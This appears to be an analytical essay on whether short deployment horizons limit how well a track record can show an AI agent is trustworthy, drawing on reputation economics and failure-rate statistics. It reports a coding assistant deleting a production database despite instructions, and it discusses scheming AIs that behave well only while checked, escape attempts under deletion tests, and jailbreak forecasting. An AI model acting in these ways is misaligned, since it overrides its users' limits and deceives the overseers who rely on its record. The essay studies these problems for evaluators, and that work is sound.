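# Short deployment horizons and the limits of learning whether an AI is trustworthy

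## What a track record can show, and how time limits it

Suppose a company has spent one month trying out an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as answering customers or changing code on its own. An employee has checked all the agent's work, and the company must now decide whether to let it work unsupervised. The main evidence is the agent's track record, meaning the observed results of its past work in tests or real use. The month is the evaluation window, the time or number of tasks over which the company judges the agent before deciding.

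Firms have long had to decide how much to entrust to a supplier they haven't tested. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models buyers who place a trial order or run a pilot project to learn whether a firm in a less developed country can handle a large one. Users of AI agents often face the same choice, and mostly make it informally. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

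Unlike most suppliers, an agent has a developer who may replace it within months, and much of its record then loses its value. The people involved may also care mainly about near-term returns. Statistics and incentives therefore both affect whether people can still use a record to distinguish a good system from one that only looks good.

### Capability, trustworthiness and types

A system capable of a task is trustworthy only if it will do the task when it matters, including when nobody is checking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. Greater coding skill would not obviously have prevented the deletion.

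The same researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks, five times per task. They measured reliability by consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and how well the models predicted their own failures. Over those two years, accuracy rose a good deal but reliability rose only a little. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it in all five runs. The researchers write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working on its own.

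An ordinary record can measure reliability in this sense, given enough tasks, but trustworthiness involves more than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals that conflict with the user's. The company would see a good month both from an agent that always works well and from one that works well only because an employee is watching.

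Economists use "type" to mean the underlying qualities of a party or system, such as ability or honesty, that others cannot observe and must infer from behaviour. Types separate when they behave differently, so that behaviour reveals them. They pool when they behave alike, in which case an observer learns nothing about the type, even after a year. A party's reputation is the probability that observers assign to its being a good type after seeing its record.

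Guive's essay *testing for scheming with model deletion* gives a simple case of pooling. The essay is about how to detect a "schemer", roughly an AI that manipulates its own training to gain power later for goals its developers did not intend. If an AI is asked whether it is scheming, both a schemer and an honest system have good reason to answer no, so the answer is almost worthless as evidence.

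### How evidence adds up

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the observations are independent, their ratios multiply. A ratio of 1, as with the schemer's "no", leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that its agent gets 99% of tasks right and that it gets 99.9% right. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the better system by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so after n successes and no failures the odds are (0.999/0.99)ⁿ to 1. They reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after n = ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.99), or 326 tasks. Telling 99.9% from 99.99% takes about ten times as many tasks. The last column below assumes an agent that handles 20 tasks a day for 21 working days a month, or 420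 tasks a month.

| Success rates to tell apart | Failure-free tasks needed for 19 to 1 | Time at 420 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 99% | 31 | under two working days |
| 99% or 99.9% | 326 | about three weeks |
| 99.9% or 99.99% | about 3,270 | about eight months |
| 99.99% or 99.999% | about 32,700 | about six and a half years |

So the one-month trial is long enough for the second comparison but provides very little evidence on the third, where 420 clean tasks move the odds only from even to about 1.5 to 1.

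These counts also assume that the system never fails, but one that succeeds 99.9% of the time still has a 28% chance of failing at least once in 326 tasks. A failure is ten times as likely at a 99% success rate as at 99.9%, so a single failure divides the odds in favor of the higher rate by ten, and the system needs about 254 more successes to make up for it. The count also rises if the company is skeptical at the start. If it begins at 9 to 1 against the higher rate, it needs 569 tasks without a failure to reach the same confidence.

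Differences this small exist between real models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates on simple maths problems generated from templates. On one template, the rate was 0.025% for a small open model from OpenAI and 0.061% for a maths model from the Qwen family. The better model would be only 1.12 times as likely as the other to complete 326 problems without a failure. The estimates rely on an evaluation size of a million and on importance sampling, which draws failure-prone cases more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for this. That works where a computer can produce and mark the problems, but a customer whose tasks are billing disputes has no such supply.

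Extrapolation is another way to learn more from a short test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses failures that don't appear in evaluation or beta testing but do once a model handles far more requests. Its method estimates the probability of a bad output on each test query, even where none occurred, and projects how the highest of those probabilities grows with the number of queries. A test of 100 failed jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse) can then support a forecast about 100,000 attempts. The method reduces the number of test queries needed, but its forecasts can be sensitive to which queries are chosen.

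### The rule of three and its assumptions

Often the company only wants to know how high the agent's failure rate could still be, without comparing two hypotheses. By the rule of three, if the agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failures in n tasks when the true failure rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. The trial's 420 clean tasks give a bound of about 0.7%. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean tasks, and 0.01% takes 30,000.

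*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons for samples above 30, at a time when some were claiming zero mortality for their series of endoscopic operations. AI developers publish similar zeros, but the rule can't be applied to them unless the number of trials, n, is also reported. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0%, without the number of trials and the rounding convention, does not even establish that the count was zero.

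How much a clean result shows depends heavily on how rare the failure is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this for tests of harmful outputs by comparing a given harm rate with one half as large. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run through 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, close to no evidence. Below roughly 1.4 harms per 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur concludes that such tests are good evidence about common harms, but that for very rare ones developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

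This arithmetic assumes that tasks are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that future tasks resemble past ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, examines what happens when these assumptions fail. Tasks that share a user, a document or an earlier conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so 2,000 such responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones. In the extreme case, where each day's 20 tasks are variants of one task and share its outcome, the company's month contains 21 trials instead of 420, and the bound on the failure rate is about 13%.

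The system also has to stay the same. For Zhao, the system includes the model's weights, standing instructions, search tools, filters and request routing, since a change to any of these can make earlier evidence less relevant. Even the model that a developer tests may be a different checkpoint (a version saved during or after training) from the one it releases. If the developer replaces the model every six months, the company sees 2,520 tasks from each version, fewer than the 3,270 it would need for the third line of the table. Statistical methods can carry some evidence from one version to the next, but using them requires an argument that the versions are alike in the relevant way, and that is often in doubt.

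The similarity of tasks is hard to judge. One evaluation that Zhao cites found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of questions. Tests designed to find faults pose a related difficulty, because they favour hard and suspicious cases and the number of faults found does not give the failure rate in use. In a classic study of IBM software, about a third of the observed faults would each surface on average once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults improves reliability a tenth as much as removing one fault that surfaces every five years.

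A clean record also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, tells them that when a study reports "zero events", they should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Similarly, an agent's record will look cleaner if the employee checking its work skims it than if they read it.

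For judging trustworthiness, the weak assumption is that later tasks will resemble those in the trial. The trial tasks differ at least in that somebody checked them. If the agent behaves differently when it detects checking, 3/n bounds only the failure rate under supervision, even if the tasks are independent, the system is frozen and the employee is careful.

More tasks of the same kind do not help with this, but better-chosen ones may. In Kaur's general version of the calculation, a test's value depends on the gap between the probability that it draws out bad behaviour from a bad system and the probability that it does so from a good one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single clean result raises the odds that the system is good by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. If both probabilities are 90%, a clean result provides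 no evidence either way. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has a test for hidden bad intentions with a known 90% detection rate.

### The discount factor and three short horizons

Whether types pool or separate depends on what they can gain and when. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to the next period's return relative to this one's. A party is patient if its δ is near 1 and myopic if its δ is near 0, meaning that it gives little or no weight to later returns. A return of 1 in every future period, starting with the next, is worth δ/(1 − δ) today.

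δ can be low because a developer is impatient, but also because the relationship may end, since a return that may never arrive counts for less. The effective δ is therefore the time discount multiplied by the chance that the relationship continues. Suppose the monthly time discount is 0.992, equivalent to an interest rate of about 10% a year, and there is a 15% chance each month that a new system replaces the present one. The effective δ is then 0.992 × 0.85, or about 0.84. The chance of replacement reduces the value of the future from 124 months of returns to 5.4. Without that chance, interest would have to be almost 19% a month to produce the same discount. So a developer that can borrow at low rates and plans far ahead can still have a short horizon for any one model. This calculation covers only the returns that end with that model, though. If customers carry their opinion of one model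 over to its successor, the developer's horizon is longer than 0.84 suggests.

"Short horizon" can therefore mean several things, which affect a track record in different ways. If the developer or AI being judged is impatient, its behaviour changes because it has less reason to give up a gain today to protect its reputation next year. The developer and the AI can also have different horizons. A company may plan for decades but train a system that responds only to immediate reward.

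An impatient customer, by contrast, does the judging. A customer who wants the savings now shortens the evaluation window, which makes all the counts in the table harder to reach. But a customer's impatience doesn't always make it harder to build a reputation. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) surveys models in which observers see an unlimited record and concludes that, in general, the informed party's patience helps it build a reputation, while the observer's patience undermines it. A patient observer may hold back from rewarding good behaviour for fear of what follows if it stops, whereas a myopic observer responds to what it expects today.

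A short-lived system's track record ends early even if everyone is patient. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) simulated repeated dealings between people and machines and found that strategies based on trust did better in long relationships than in short ones, because the fixed effort of establishing trust takes up a larger share of a short one. A short life can also affect how the system behaves, if it can plan. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. That gives it less reason to wait before acting on its goals, unless it expects those successors to pursue the same goals after replacing it.

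### Why impatience can also reveal a bad type

Short horizons can also help anyone relying on a record. A bad type that behaves well during a trial gives up what it could take now in order to take more once the checking stops. Impatience weakens this motive to imitate a good type, as well as the motive to behave well.

*Cooperation in Community Interaction without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) studies a population in which some members are myopic and nobody can look up a stranger's past. New partners go through a testing phase and cooperate if it succeeds. The myopic members make this cooperation possible, because the risk of meeting one deters people from cheating a partner and starting again with someone else. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, partners also choose the stakes. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time,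 and their behavior quickly reveals which type each partner is.

Carlsmith draws a similar contrast for AI in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An AI that wants only the reward from its current training episode is misaligned, but its developers can expose it with an honest test, because it will misbehave if they offer it that reward for doing so. A schemer with long-term goals responds to such tests much less reliably, since revealing itself would jeopardize those goals. Guive's proposal tries to remove this reason to hide by credibly telling the AI that its developers will soon delete it, and offering it a reward if it admits to scheming. Guive guesses that a schemer would try to escape with probability 0.55 and a non-schemer with probability 0.05, so an attempt would raise the probability that the AI is a schemer from 10% to about 55%. If the AI quietly accepted deletion, the probability that it isn't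 a schemer would rise only from 90% to about 96%, in part because a schemer might accept deletion to help later systems with similar goals.

A customer will seldom know which case applies, since patience is itself hidden. Maor and Solan's *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) studies a repeated game in which each player is uncertain how patient the other is.

Whether checking exposes a bad type depends on both how patient it is and how long the checking lasts. Suppose a bad type can take 3 units now and reveal itself, or wait until the customer stops checking and take 20, and that honest work in the meantime is worth nothing to it. With a monthly δ of 0.992, waiting is better unless the checking lasts almost twenty years. With the effective δ of 0.84 from above, that limit falls to about eleven months. Only a nearly myopic bad type, with a δ of 0.1, would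 reveal itself in a one-month trial. At 0.84, the bad type is impatient enough for a year of checking to expose it, but a customer who is also in a hurry and stops after the first month will see only good behaviour.

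## Sellers and repeat buyers: how much patience reputation needs

Economists have worked out how patient a seller must be for its reputation to keep it honest. In the simplest model, a seller deals with buyers once a month and earns v each month it is honest. It can also cheat, as a developer might by quietly running a cheaper and worse system under the same name. Cheating earns it v + g that month, but the buyers then leave for good. If a dollar earned next month is worth δ dollars to the seller today, staying honest is worth v/(1 − δ), counting this month. Honesty therefore pays only if δ is at least g/(v + g).

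If v = 1 and g = 4, the threshold is 0.8. A developer with a monthly δ of 0.992 is well above it. If that developer also has a 15% chance of replacing its system each month, its effective δ is 0.84, only slightly above the threshold. If the chance rises above about 19%, so that a system lasts about five months on average, the developer does better by cheating right away, even though it discounts money exactly as before.

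Slow detection raises the threshold. If buyers take three months to notice that the seller is cheating, the seller collects v + g three times before losing them, and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ g/(v + g). The monthly δ must then be at least 0.93, which for this developer requires an expected system life of almost 16 months.

Everyone in this game knows that the seller is an opportunist and knows its payoffs, so the record matters only because buyers leave if it shows cheating. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) points out that however many times a firm has been honest in such a game, customers have no more reason to expect honesty than on the first day. Patience makes honest trade possible but doesn't guarantee it, because buyers who expect cheating will stay away, and then the seller has no sales to protect.

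Their standard example, also used in the calculations below, is a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses a customised or a standard product. On a customised order, the firm earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. On a standard order, it earns nothing from high effort and 1 from low effort. Customers prefer the customised product only if they think high effort is more likely than not. If the firm is patient enough, it can earn any average payoff between 1 and 2 in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own plan.

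### The chain store paradox

A known end date prevents honest trade even when the seller is very patient. Suppose a developer announces the month in which it will withdraw a system. In that month the developer has no future sales to protect, so it cheats, and buyers who foresee this stay away. That leaves it with no future sales to protect in the month before, so it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first.

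The economist Reinhard Selten made this difficulty well known in 1978 with a story about a chain store that has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open against it. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses a version with the following payoffs. If the rival stays out, it earns 0 and the store earns a, which is greater than 1. If the rival enters and the store gives way, the rival earns b, which is between 0 and 1, and the store earns 0. If the store starts a price war instead, it loses 1 and the rival earns b − 1, which is also a loss.

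A price war in the last town cannot deter anyone, so the store gives way there and, by the backward argument, in every earlier town. Yet most people would expect it to fight early rivals to frighten off later ones. In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) imagines a store with a thousand towns to defend that has fought the first hundred entrants. By the backward argument, the next entrant should still expect no resistance. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) trace the paradox to the assumption that every rival is certain of the store's payoffs and certain that the other rivals are too. Under that assumption, nothing the store does can change what rivals expect it to do next.

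Both papers replace this certainty with a small doubt. In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals believe with probability p that the store is strong, meaning that it profits from price wars. In Milgrom and Roberts's, they allow a small chance that the store follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Either kind of store is a commitment type, which always behaves in one fixed way. An ordinary store loses money on every price war, but it now has a reason to fight, because if it gives way even once, all later rivals will know they can safely enter. It therefore imitates the commitment type until near the end.

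How near depends on b and p. A rival gains by entering only if the chance of a price war is below b. In the last town only a strong store fights, so the rival enters if p is below b. With two towns left and p below b, the ordinary store fights just often enough that a price war would raise its reputation to b, where the last rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule the total chance of a price war is then p/b, so the rival enters only if p is below b². Each further town multiplies this threshold by b, so with n towns left the rival stays out if p is above bⁿ.

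If b is 0.5 and p is 1%, deterrence is certain only while seven or more towns remain, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.8% and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Cutting p tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the threshold only to ten towns.

In a chain of 100 towns, the first 94 rivals stay out, and the store's reputation is still 1%. Either type would have fought them, so the rivals have learned nothing about the store's type. When six towns are left, a rival enters, and an ordinary store has only about a 31% chance of fighting it. If it gives way, everyone learns its type. If it fights, its reputation rises to about 3%, and reaches 50% if the store keeps fighting through the second-to-last town. A chain with only six towns begins at this stage, so an ordinary store has about a 69% chance of revealing its type to the first rival.

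Kreps and Wilson find that an impatient ordinary store gives way even sooner. If its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), it gives way at the first entry, however many towns remain. This is the threshold from the trust game, with a as the regular profit and 1 as what the store saves by not fighting. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a reputation is worth more, and a firm will pay more to get one, when the horizon is longer or the discount factor is higher.

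Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that an ordinary store may fight even if every rival knows it is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Mailath and Samuelson add that honest selling can also survive a known last date if there is a small chance that the seller is a commitment type, one that always sells honestly. A developer that has announced a withdrawal date can therefore have good reason to keep up quality for most of a system's life, but much less reason towards the end.

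### How often buyers can be surprised

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, obtained a far more general result than those above, which apply to particular games. They found the least that a patient seller can earn, without working out how it will behave. The seller faces a series of buyers who each deal with it once, see the whole record and do what is best for themselves that day. The result requires buyers to give some probability, however small, to a commitment type that always takes the action the seller would most like to bind itself to. In the product example, this action is high effort, and the commitment payoff, which is what the firm earns when customers expect high effort, is 2.

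Wolitzky's version of the proof limits how many times high effort can surprise customers. Suppose customers begin with a 1% belief in the commitment type, and the firm delivers high effort every time. In each period customers expect high effort with some probability x, averaged over all the types the firm might be. When they see it, they divide their probability for the commitment type by x, following Bayes' rule. A customer holds back and orders the standard product only if x is at most one half, so whenever a customer holds back and then sees high effort, the probability of the commitment type at least doubles. This can happen at most six times, because six doublings take the probability from 1% to 64% and a seventh would take it past 100%.

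In general the number of surprises is at most k = ln(prior)/ln(threshold belief), where the prior is the initial probability of the commitment type and the threshold belief is the value of x at which buyers stop holding back. Here k is ln 0.01/ln 0.5, or about 6.6, which can safely be rounded up to 7.

In the worst case, all the surprises come at the start, so the seller earns its worst payoff for k periods and at least its commitment payoff in every later one. Its average payoff is therefore at least δᵏ times the commitment payoff plus (1 − δᵏ) times the worst payoff. Any seller could imitate the commitment type, so no equilibrium can give it less than this.

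With a δ of 0.99, δ⁷ is 0.93, so the firm in the example is guaranteed at least 0.93 × 2, or 1.86. With a δ of 0.5, δ⁷ is 0.008 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.016, which is no use to a firm that can always get 1 from low effort. The minimum exceeds 1 only when δ is above about 0.906. By the trust-game calculation, high effort in this example is possible from a δ of 0.5, if customers expect it. The developer with an effective δ of 0.84 falls between these two thresholds, so it may earn and deserve its customers' trust, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

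*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) describes the same difficulty in games that one player's actions can end for good. The expected number of periods may be much smaller than the number of surprises buyers need. A system with a 15% monthly chance of replacement lasts 6.7 months on average, so six surprises at one a month would take nearly all of that time.

But k is a number of dealings, and a system may have many in a month. Kreps and Wilson found that the store's behaviour depends on how many occasions it has left to prove it is tough. When they divided the same stretch of time into ever more frequent encounters over ever smaller stakes, rivals stayed out until the last instant. An agent that handles 20 tasks a day could get through seven surprises within half a day, if each customer saw how the previous task had gone.

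A firm can build a reputation only if buyers see evidence of how it behaves. Mailath and Samuelson describe a variant in which the customer first decides whether to buy, and only a sale reveals the firm's effort. If customers expect low effort, they don't buy, so the firm has no chance to show them high effort. In one equilibrium, the firm earns nothing however patient it is, even though customers think it might be the commitment type. A trial like the company's avoids this problem because someone has agreed to use the agent and look at the results.

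### Noisy observation

Customers usually see results and have to infer effort from them, even though a careful agent can fail at a hard task and a careless one can succeed by luck. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the result to this case. If different actions lead to different patterns of results, then as δ approaches 1, the seller's lowest and highest possible earnings both approach what it would earn by making a public commitment.

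But noise slows the process a great deal. Mailath and Samuelson measure surprise by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio from one observation. If the firm always makes a high effort, the total surprise over all periods cannot exceed −ln(prior), or 4.6 for a prior of 1%. When customers see effort exactly, each period in which they hold back adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total, which again limits the number of such periods to 6.6. Suppose instead that customers see only results, which are good two times in three after high effort and one time in three after low effort. Each such period may then add as little as 0.057, so there may be as many as 81 of them on average.

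The same survey's payoff bound for the noisy case is about 2 × (1 − 81.3(1 − δ)), or zero where that is negative. The bound exceeds 1 only when δ is above 0.994. Even a developer that never replaces its system and has a monthly δ of 0.992 falls below that threshold if customers see one result a month. More frequent results help, as the table shows for a system with the 15% monthly chance of replacement. Each row divides the same expected life into more dealings, and every new customer sees all earlier results.

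| Results that customers see | δ from one dealing to the next | Floor if they see effort exactly | Floor if results are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 0.843 | 0.61 | 0 |
| One a working day | 0.992 | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| 20 a working day | 0.9996 | 1.99 | 1.93 |

A floor below 1 guarantees the firm no more than it could get from low effort. A short-lived system can therefore have a strong incentive to behave well if customers get quick and plentiful feedback on its work and share it. If feedback is slow or hard to interpret, the system has too little time to benefit from behaving well. The figures also assume a 1% prior and independent results. Correlated tasks would weaken this evidence, as they did the counts in the previous section.

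### Learning the type in the long run

Noise can also stop a seller from keeping up a false reputation for ever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that if the seller is an ordinary type and buyers observe its actions imperfectly, the probability they give to the commitment type almost surely falls to zero in the long run. The theorem applies when any result can follow any action, buyers could eventually tell actions apart by their results, and the imitated action would not be worth taking in a single dealing.

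When customers see effort exactly, one lapse reveals the firm's type, so there are equilibria in which it never lapses and customers never learn its type. When customers see only noisy results, as Cripps and colleagues explain, a good reputation itself gives the firm a reason to lapse. Customers who firmly expect high effort attribute a single bad result to bad luck, so an occasional lapse barely hurts the firm. But if the firm keeps lapsing, its average results differ from those of a type that never lapses, and customers eventually learn its type.

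This result is consistent with the earlier guarantee of a high payoff because the two theorems concern different stretches of time. Fudenberg and Levine fix the buyers' initial belief and then consider a seller patient enough, given that belief, for the guarantee to hold. Cripps and colleagues fix the seller's patience and let time run until the belief is so low that the seller is no longer patient enough. Wolitzky points out that a seller's average payoff depends mainly on roughly the first 1/(1 − δ) periods. At a monthly δ of 0.84, that is about the first six months, so anything customers learn in the third year comes too late to matter to the developer.

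The theorem does not limit how long buyers may take to learn which type of firm they face. In the noisy example, if an ordinary firm slacks in one dealing in ten, customers who start with even odds would need about 1,200 results on average to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the firm is not the commitment type. At 420 results a month, that would take just under three months. If the firm slacks in one dealing in a hundred, they would need about 118,000 results, or 23 years. A firm that imitates the commitment type more closely takes longer to detect, and few software products stay in use for 23 years.

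Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs some source of fresh uncertainty about types. In one version, described by Wolitzky, the seller's type has a small, constant chance of being redrawn each period, which restores the guarantee at later dates as well. A developer that regularly replaces its models may create similar uncertainty. Its customers can never be quite sure what they are dealing with, so it still has a reason to work for a good reputation.

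### Good behaviour that hides the type

A patient seller has good reason to behave well while buyers are watching, so under the theorems a buyer can often use its record to predict its next action. But the theorems undermine using the record to tell whether the seller is committed to behaving well. In Wolitzky's account, the buyer learns only that the seller will take the good action. A record that committed and uncommitted sellers would both have produced doesn't change the odds that the seller is committed.

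The difference doesn't matter to a customer who deals once and cares only about today's service. It matters when the value of the deal also depends on the seller's type. In Wolitzky's example, restaurant diners want a cook who is both able and hardworking. A long record of hard work convinces them that the cook will keep working hard, but not necessarily that the cook is able, so the general guarantee of a high payoff fails. The guarantee holds again under conditions that make hard work a sign of ability too, roughly because hard work comes more easily to better cooks.

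A customer who plans ahead also has to consider how the seller will react later. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, a seller takes the same good action in every period. If the buyer responds fully, each of them gets 10, but if the buyer responds guardedly, the buyer gets 9 and the seller takes a loss. The buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the seller is ordinary, a 10% chance that it is a commitment type, and a 10% chance that it is a type that behaves just as well until the buyer departs from the expected pattern, then punishes the buyer in every later period.

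In one equilibrium, the buyer alternates between the two responses and earns 9.5 on average. Always giving the full response would earn it 10 with 90% probability and at most 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of at most 9.1. So the buyer never tries this and never learns which type of seller it faces, even though it is certain what the seller will do next. A buyer who cared only about today's payoff would take the 10.

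The company faces a similar problem when deciding whether to stop checking its AI agent, because the agent may have behaved well that month because it was being checked. The chain store's rivals faced the same problem after 94 quiet towns.

Levine and Fudenberg's bound also doesn't guarantee that buyers do well. It guarantees what a seller can earn by always behaving well, but another plan may earn the seller more. Pei (2023) notes in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* that their model also has equilibria in which a patient seller rarely takes the good action and buyers do as badly as if they had no reputation to rely on.

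Direct evidence of a firm's type can weaken its incentive to behave well. Mailath and Samuelson add to the product example a public signal in each period that is unrelated to the firm's effort but more likely to be favourable if the firm is the commitment type, like an inspection of the firm rather than its work. If the signal is right 60% of the time, a very patient ordinary firm is still guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77, because customers who have almost decided that it is ordinary are all the more surprised by high effort. If the signal is right more than about 78% of the time, the method no longer guarantees the firm anything useful. The firm may still behave well, but customers who already know its type have less reason to be impressed by high effort.

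## Online sellers and replaceable AI agents: records that are short or can be reset

In most of the models in the previous section, every buyer sees the whole record. Real buyers usually see less, because they read only the latest reviews, the seller has had bad ones deleted, or a seller with a bad reputation has opened a new account. AI developers also cut records short when they replace a model, because the new version starts with no record of its own.

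### Buyers who see only the recent past

Looking into a seller's past takes time and money. Liu (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, builds this cost into a reputation model. A long-lived firm is either good or opportunistic, and each customer deals with it once, after deciding how much of its past to pay to see. Because of the cost, no customer checks more than a certain number of past periods. The opportunistic firm behaves well until its last lapse is too old for any customer to see, then cheats the customers who trust it most. An earlier version of the paper found that in every equilibrium of a wide class of games, the firm builds a reputation, exploits it and builds it again.

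Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study buyers who see only the last few periods of the seller's conduct. Suppose buyers can look back 12 months, and a seller cheated nine months ago. A buyer who sees this knows that the seller is an opportunist, but may still trust it to some extent, because it will have a clean record in about three months if it doesn't cheat again. So trust grows as the lapse ages, even though buyers still know the seller's type. Buyers who arrive after the lapse has dropped out of view lose, because they can't distinguish this seller from an honest one. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble, in which informed buyers benefit at the expense of the uninformed buyers who come later.

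### When a short memory is enough

Pei's model of short memories gives a more hopeful result. Buyers see only how many times the seller took each action in its last K dealings, not the order in which it took them. In a natural class of games, a sufficiently patient seller can still secure about what it would earn by committing to good conduct.

In the product example from the previous section, a firm earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort on a customised order, and 0 and 1 on a standard one. Suppose buyers see how many of the firm's last three efforts were low, and order the standard product if any were. A firm that always makes a high effort earns 2 per dealing. A firm that repeatedly cheats once and then makes three high efforts to clear its record earns 3, 0, 0 and 0, or 0.75 per dealing on average.

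A third plan is to cheat in every third dealing. Each new lapse then enters the buyers' count just as the old one leaves it, so they always see exactly one. This plan earns only 0.33. The cycle's 0.75 is a weighted average of the two steady plans, a quarter of the 2 from never cheating plus three quarters of this 0.33. If buyers instead forgave a single lapse and kept ordering the customised product, cheating every third time would earn 2.33 and the cycle 2.25, which is an average with the same weights. So in the long run, at least one steady plan always earns as much as building up a reputation and then exploiting it.

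If opportunists don't cycle, each of them cheats from a clean record at most once. A buyer who sees a clean record is therefore unlikely to be dealing with an opportunist who is about to cheat, and can reasonably trust the seller.

The argument depends on two assumptions, and Liu and Skrzypacz assume the opposite of both. The first is that buyers see only counts, not the order of the seller's actions. If they could see the order, they would notice that a fresh lapse had replaced the old one, and they could trust the seller more as a lapse aged, which is how a bubble grows. The second is that the seller gains no more by cheating a trusting buyer than by cheating a wary one, as in the product example, where the gain is 1 in both cases. Suppose instead that with a clean record honest work earns 2 and cheating earns 3.5, while after a lapse they earn 1.8 and 2.1. The cycle then earns 2.225, more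 than staying clean (2) or cheating every third time (1.9). Unequal gains seem more realistic for an AI agent, because customers who trust an agent usually give it larger jobs and wider access.

The result also requires patience, because the averages above don't account for the cycle's best payoff coming first. If δ is 0.3 from one dealing to the next, the firm in the product example would rather take 3 immediately and rebuild afterwards than earn 2 every time.

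### What happened on eBay

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used a panel of eBay seller histories to follow sellers before and after bad ratings. When a seller received its first negative feedback, its weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. Over ten weeks, the old rate would increase sales by 63% and the new one would reduce them by 57%. Later negative ratings came 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay. Just before they left, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

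The 2004 working paper version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* includes a model that fits this pattern. In it, a seller has less reputation to protect after a first negative rating and makes less effort, so further complaints come sooner. The seller's sales and prices fall, and a seller with a bad enough record may leave and perhaps return under another name.

The bad ratings before exit also look like the last towns of the chain store, where good behaviour no longer brings any future gain. But ratings alone can't show why a seller got worse. Some sellers may have stopped trying because they had decided to leave, while others may have been driven out by problems such as an unreliable supplier. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller who already has complaints. The fall in sales is the firmer finding, because it shows that buyers reacted to bad ratings, and most strongly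 to the first.

### Erased records and new names

A record can also mislead because bad results are missing from it. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, cites research which found that 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, although far more than 0.7% of buyers had complained to customer service. Some online sellers try to get bad reviews deleted by bribing customers or threatening to sue them.

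In Pei's model, an honest seller always supplies good products and never erases its results. An opportunist chooses what to supply and can then erase the result. Erasing it costs less than supplying good products would have. Buyers see the results that remain, but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

An opportunist still has reason to supply good products sometimes, because buyers trust a long good record, and a seller with one can earn even more than its commitment payoff. But if sellers stay in business long enough, a patient opportunist's lifetime payoff falls close to what it would get with no reputation, even if buyers think opportunists are rare.

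The reason is that buyers become suspicious of short records. Suppose 99% of sellers are honest and the other 1% cheat and erase every time, so that their records are always empty. An honest seller's record is empty only at its first dealing. If sellers last ten dealings on average, a buyer who meets an empty record should still think the seller 91% likely to be honest. If they last a thousand, the figure is 9%, because most sellers with empty records are old opportunists. (In the full model some opportunists build up records, which complicates the sum but not the idea.)

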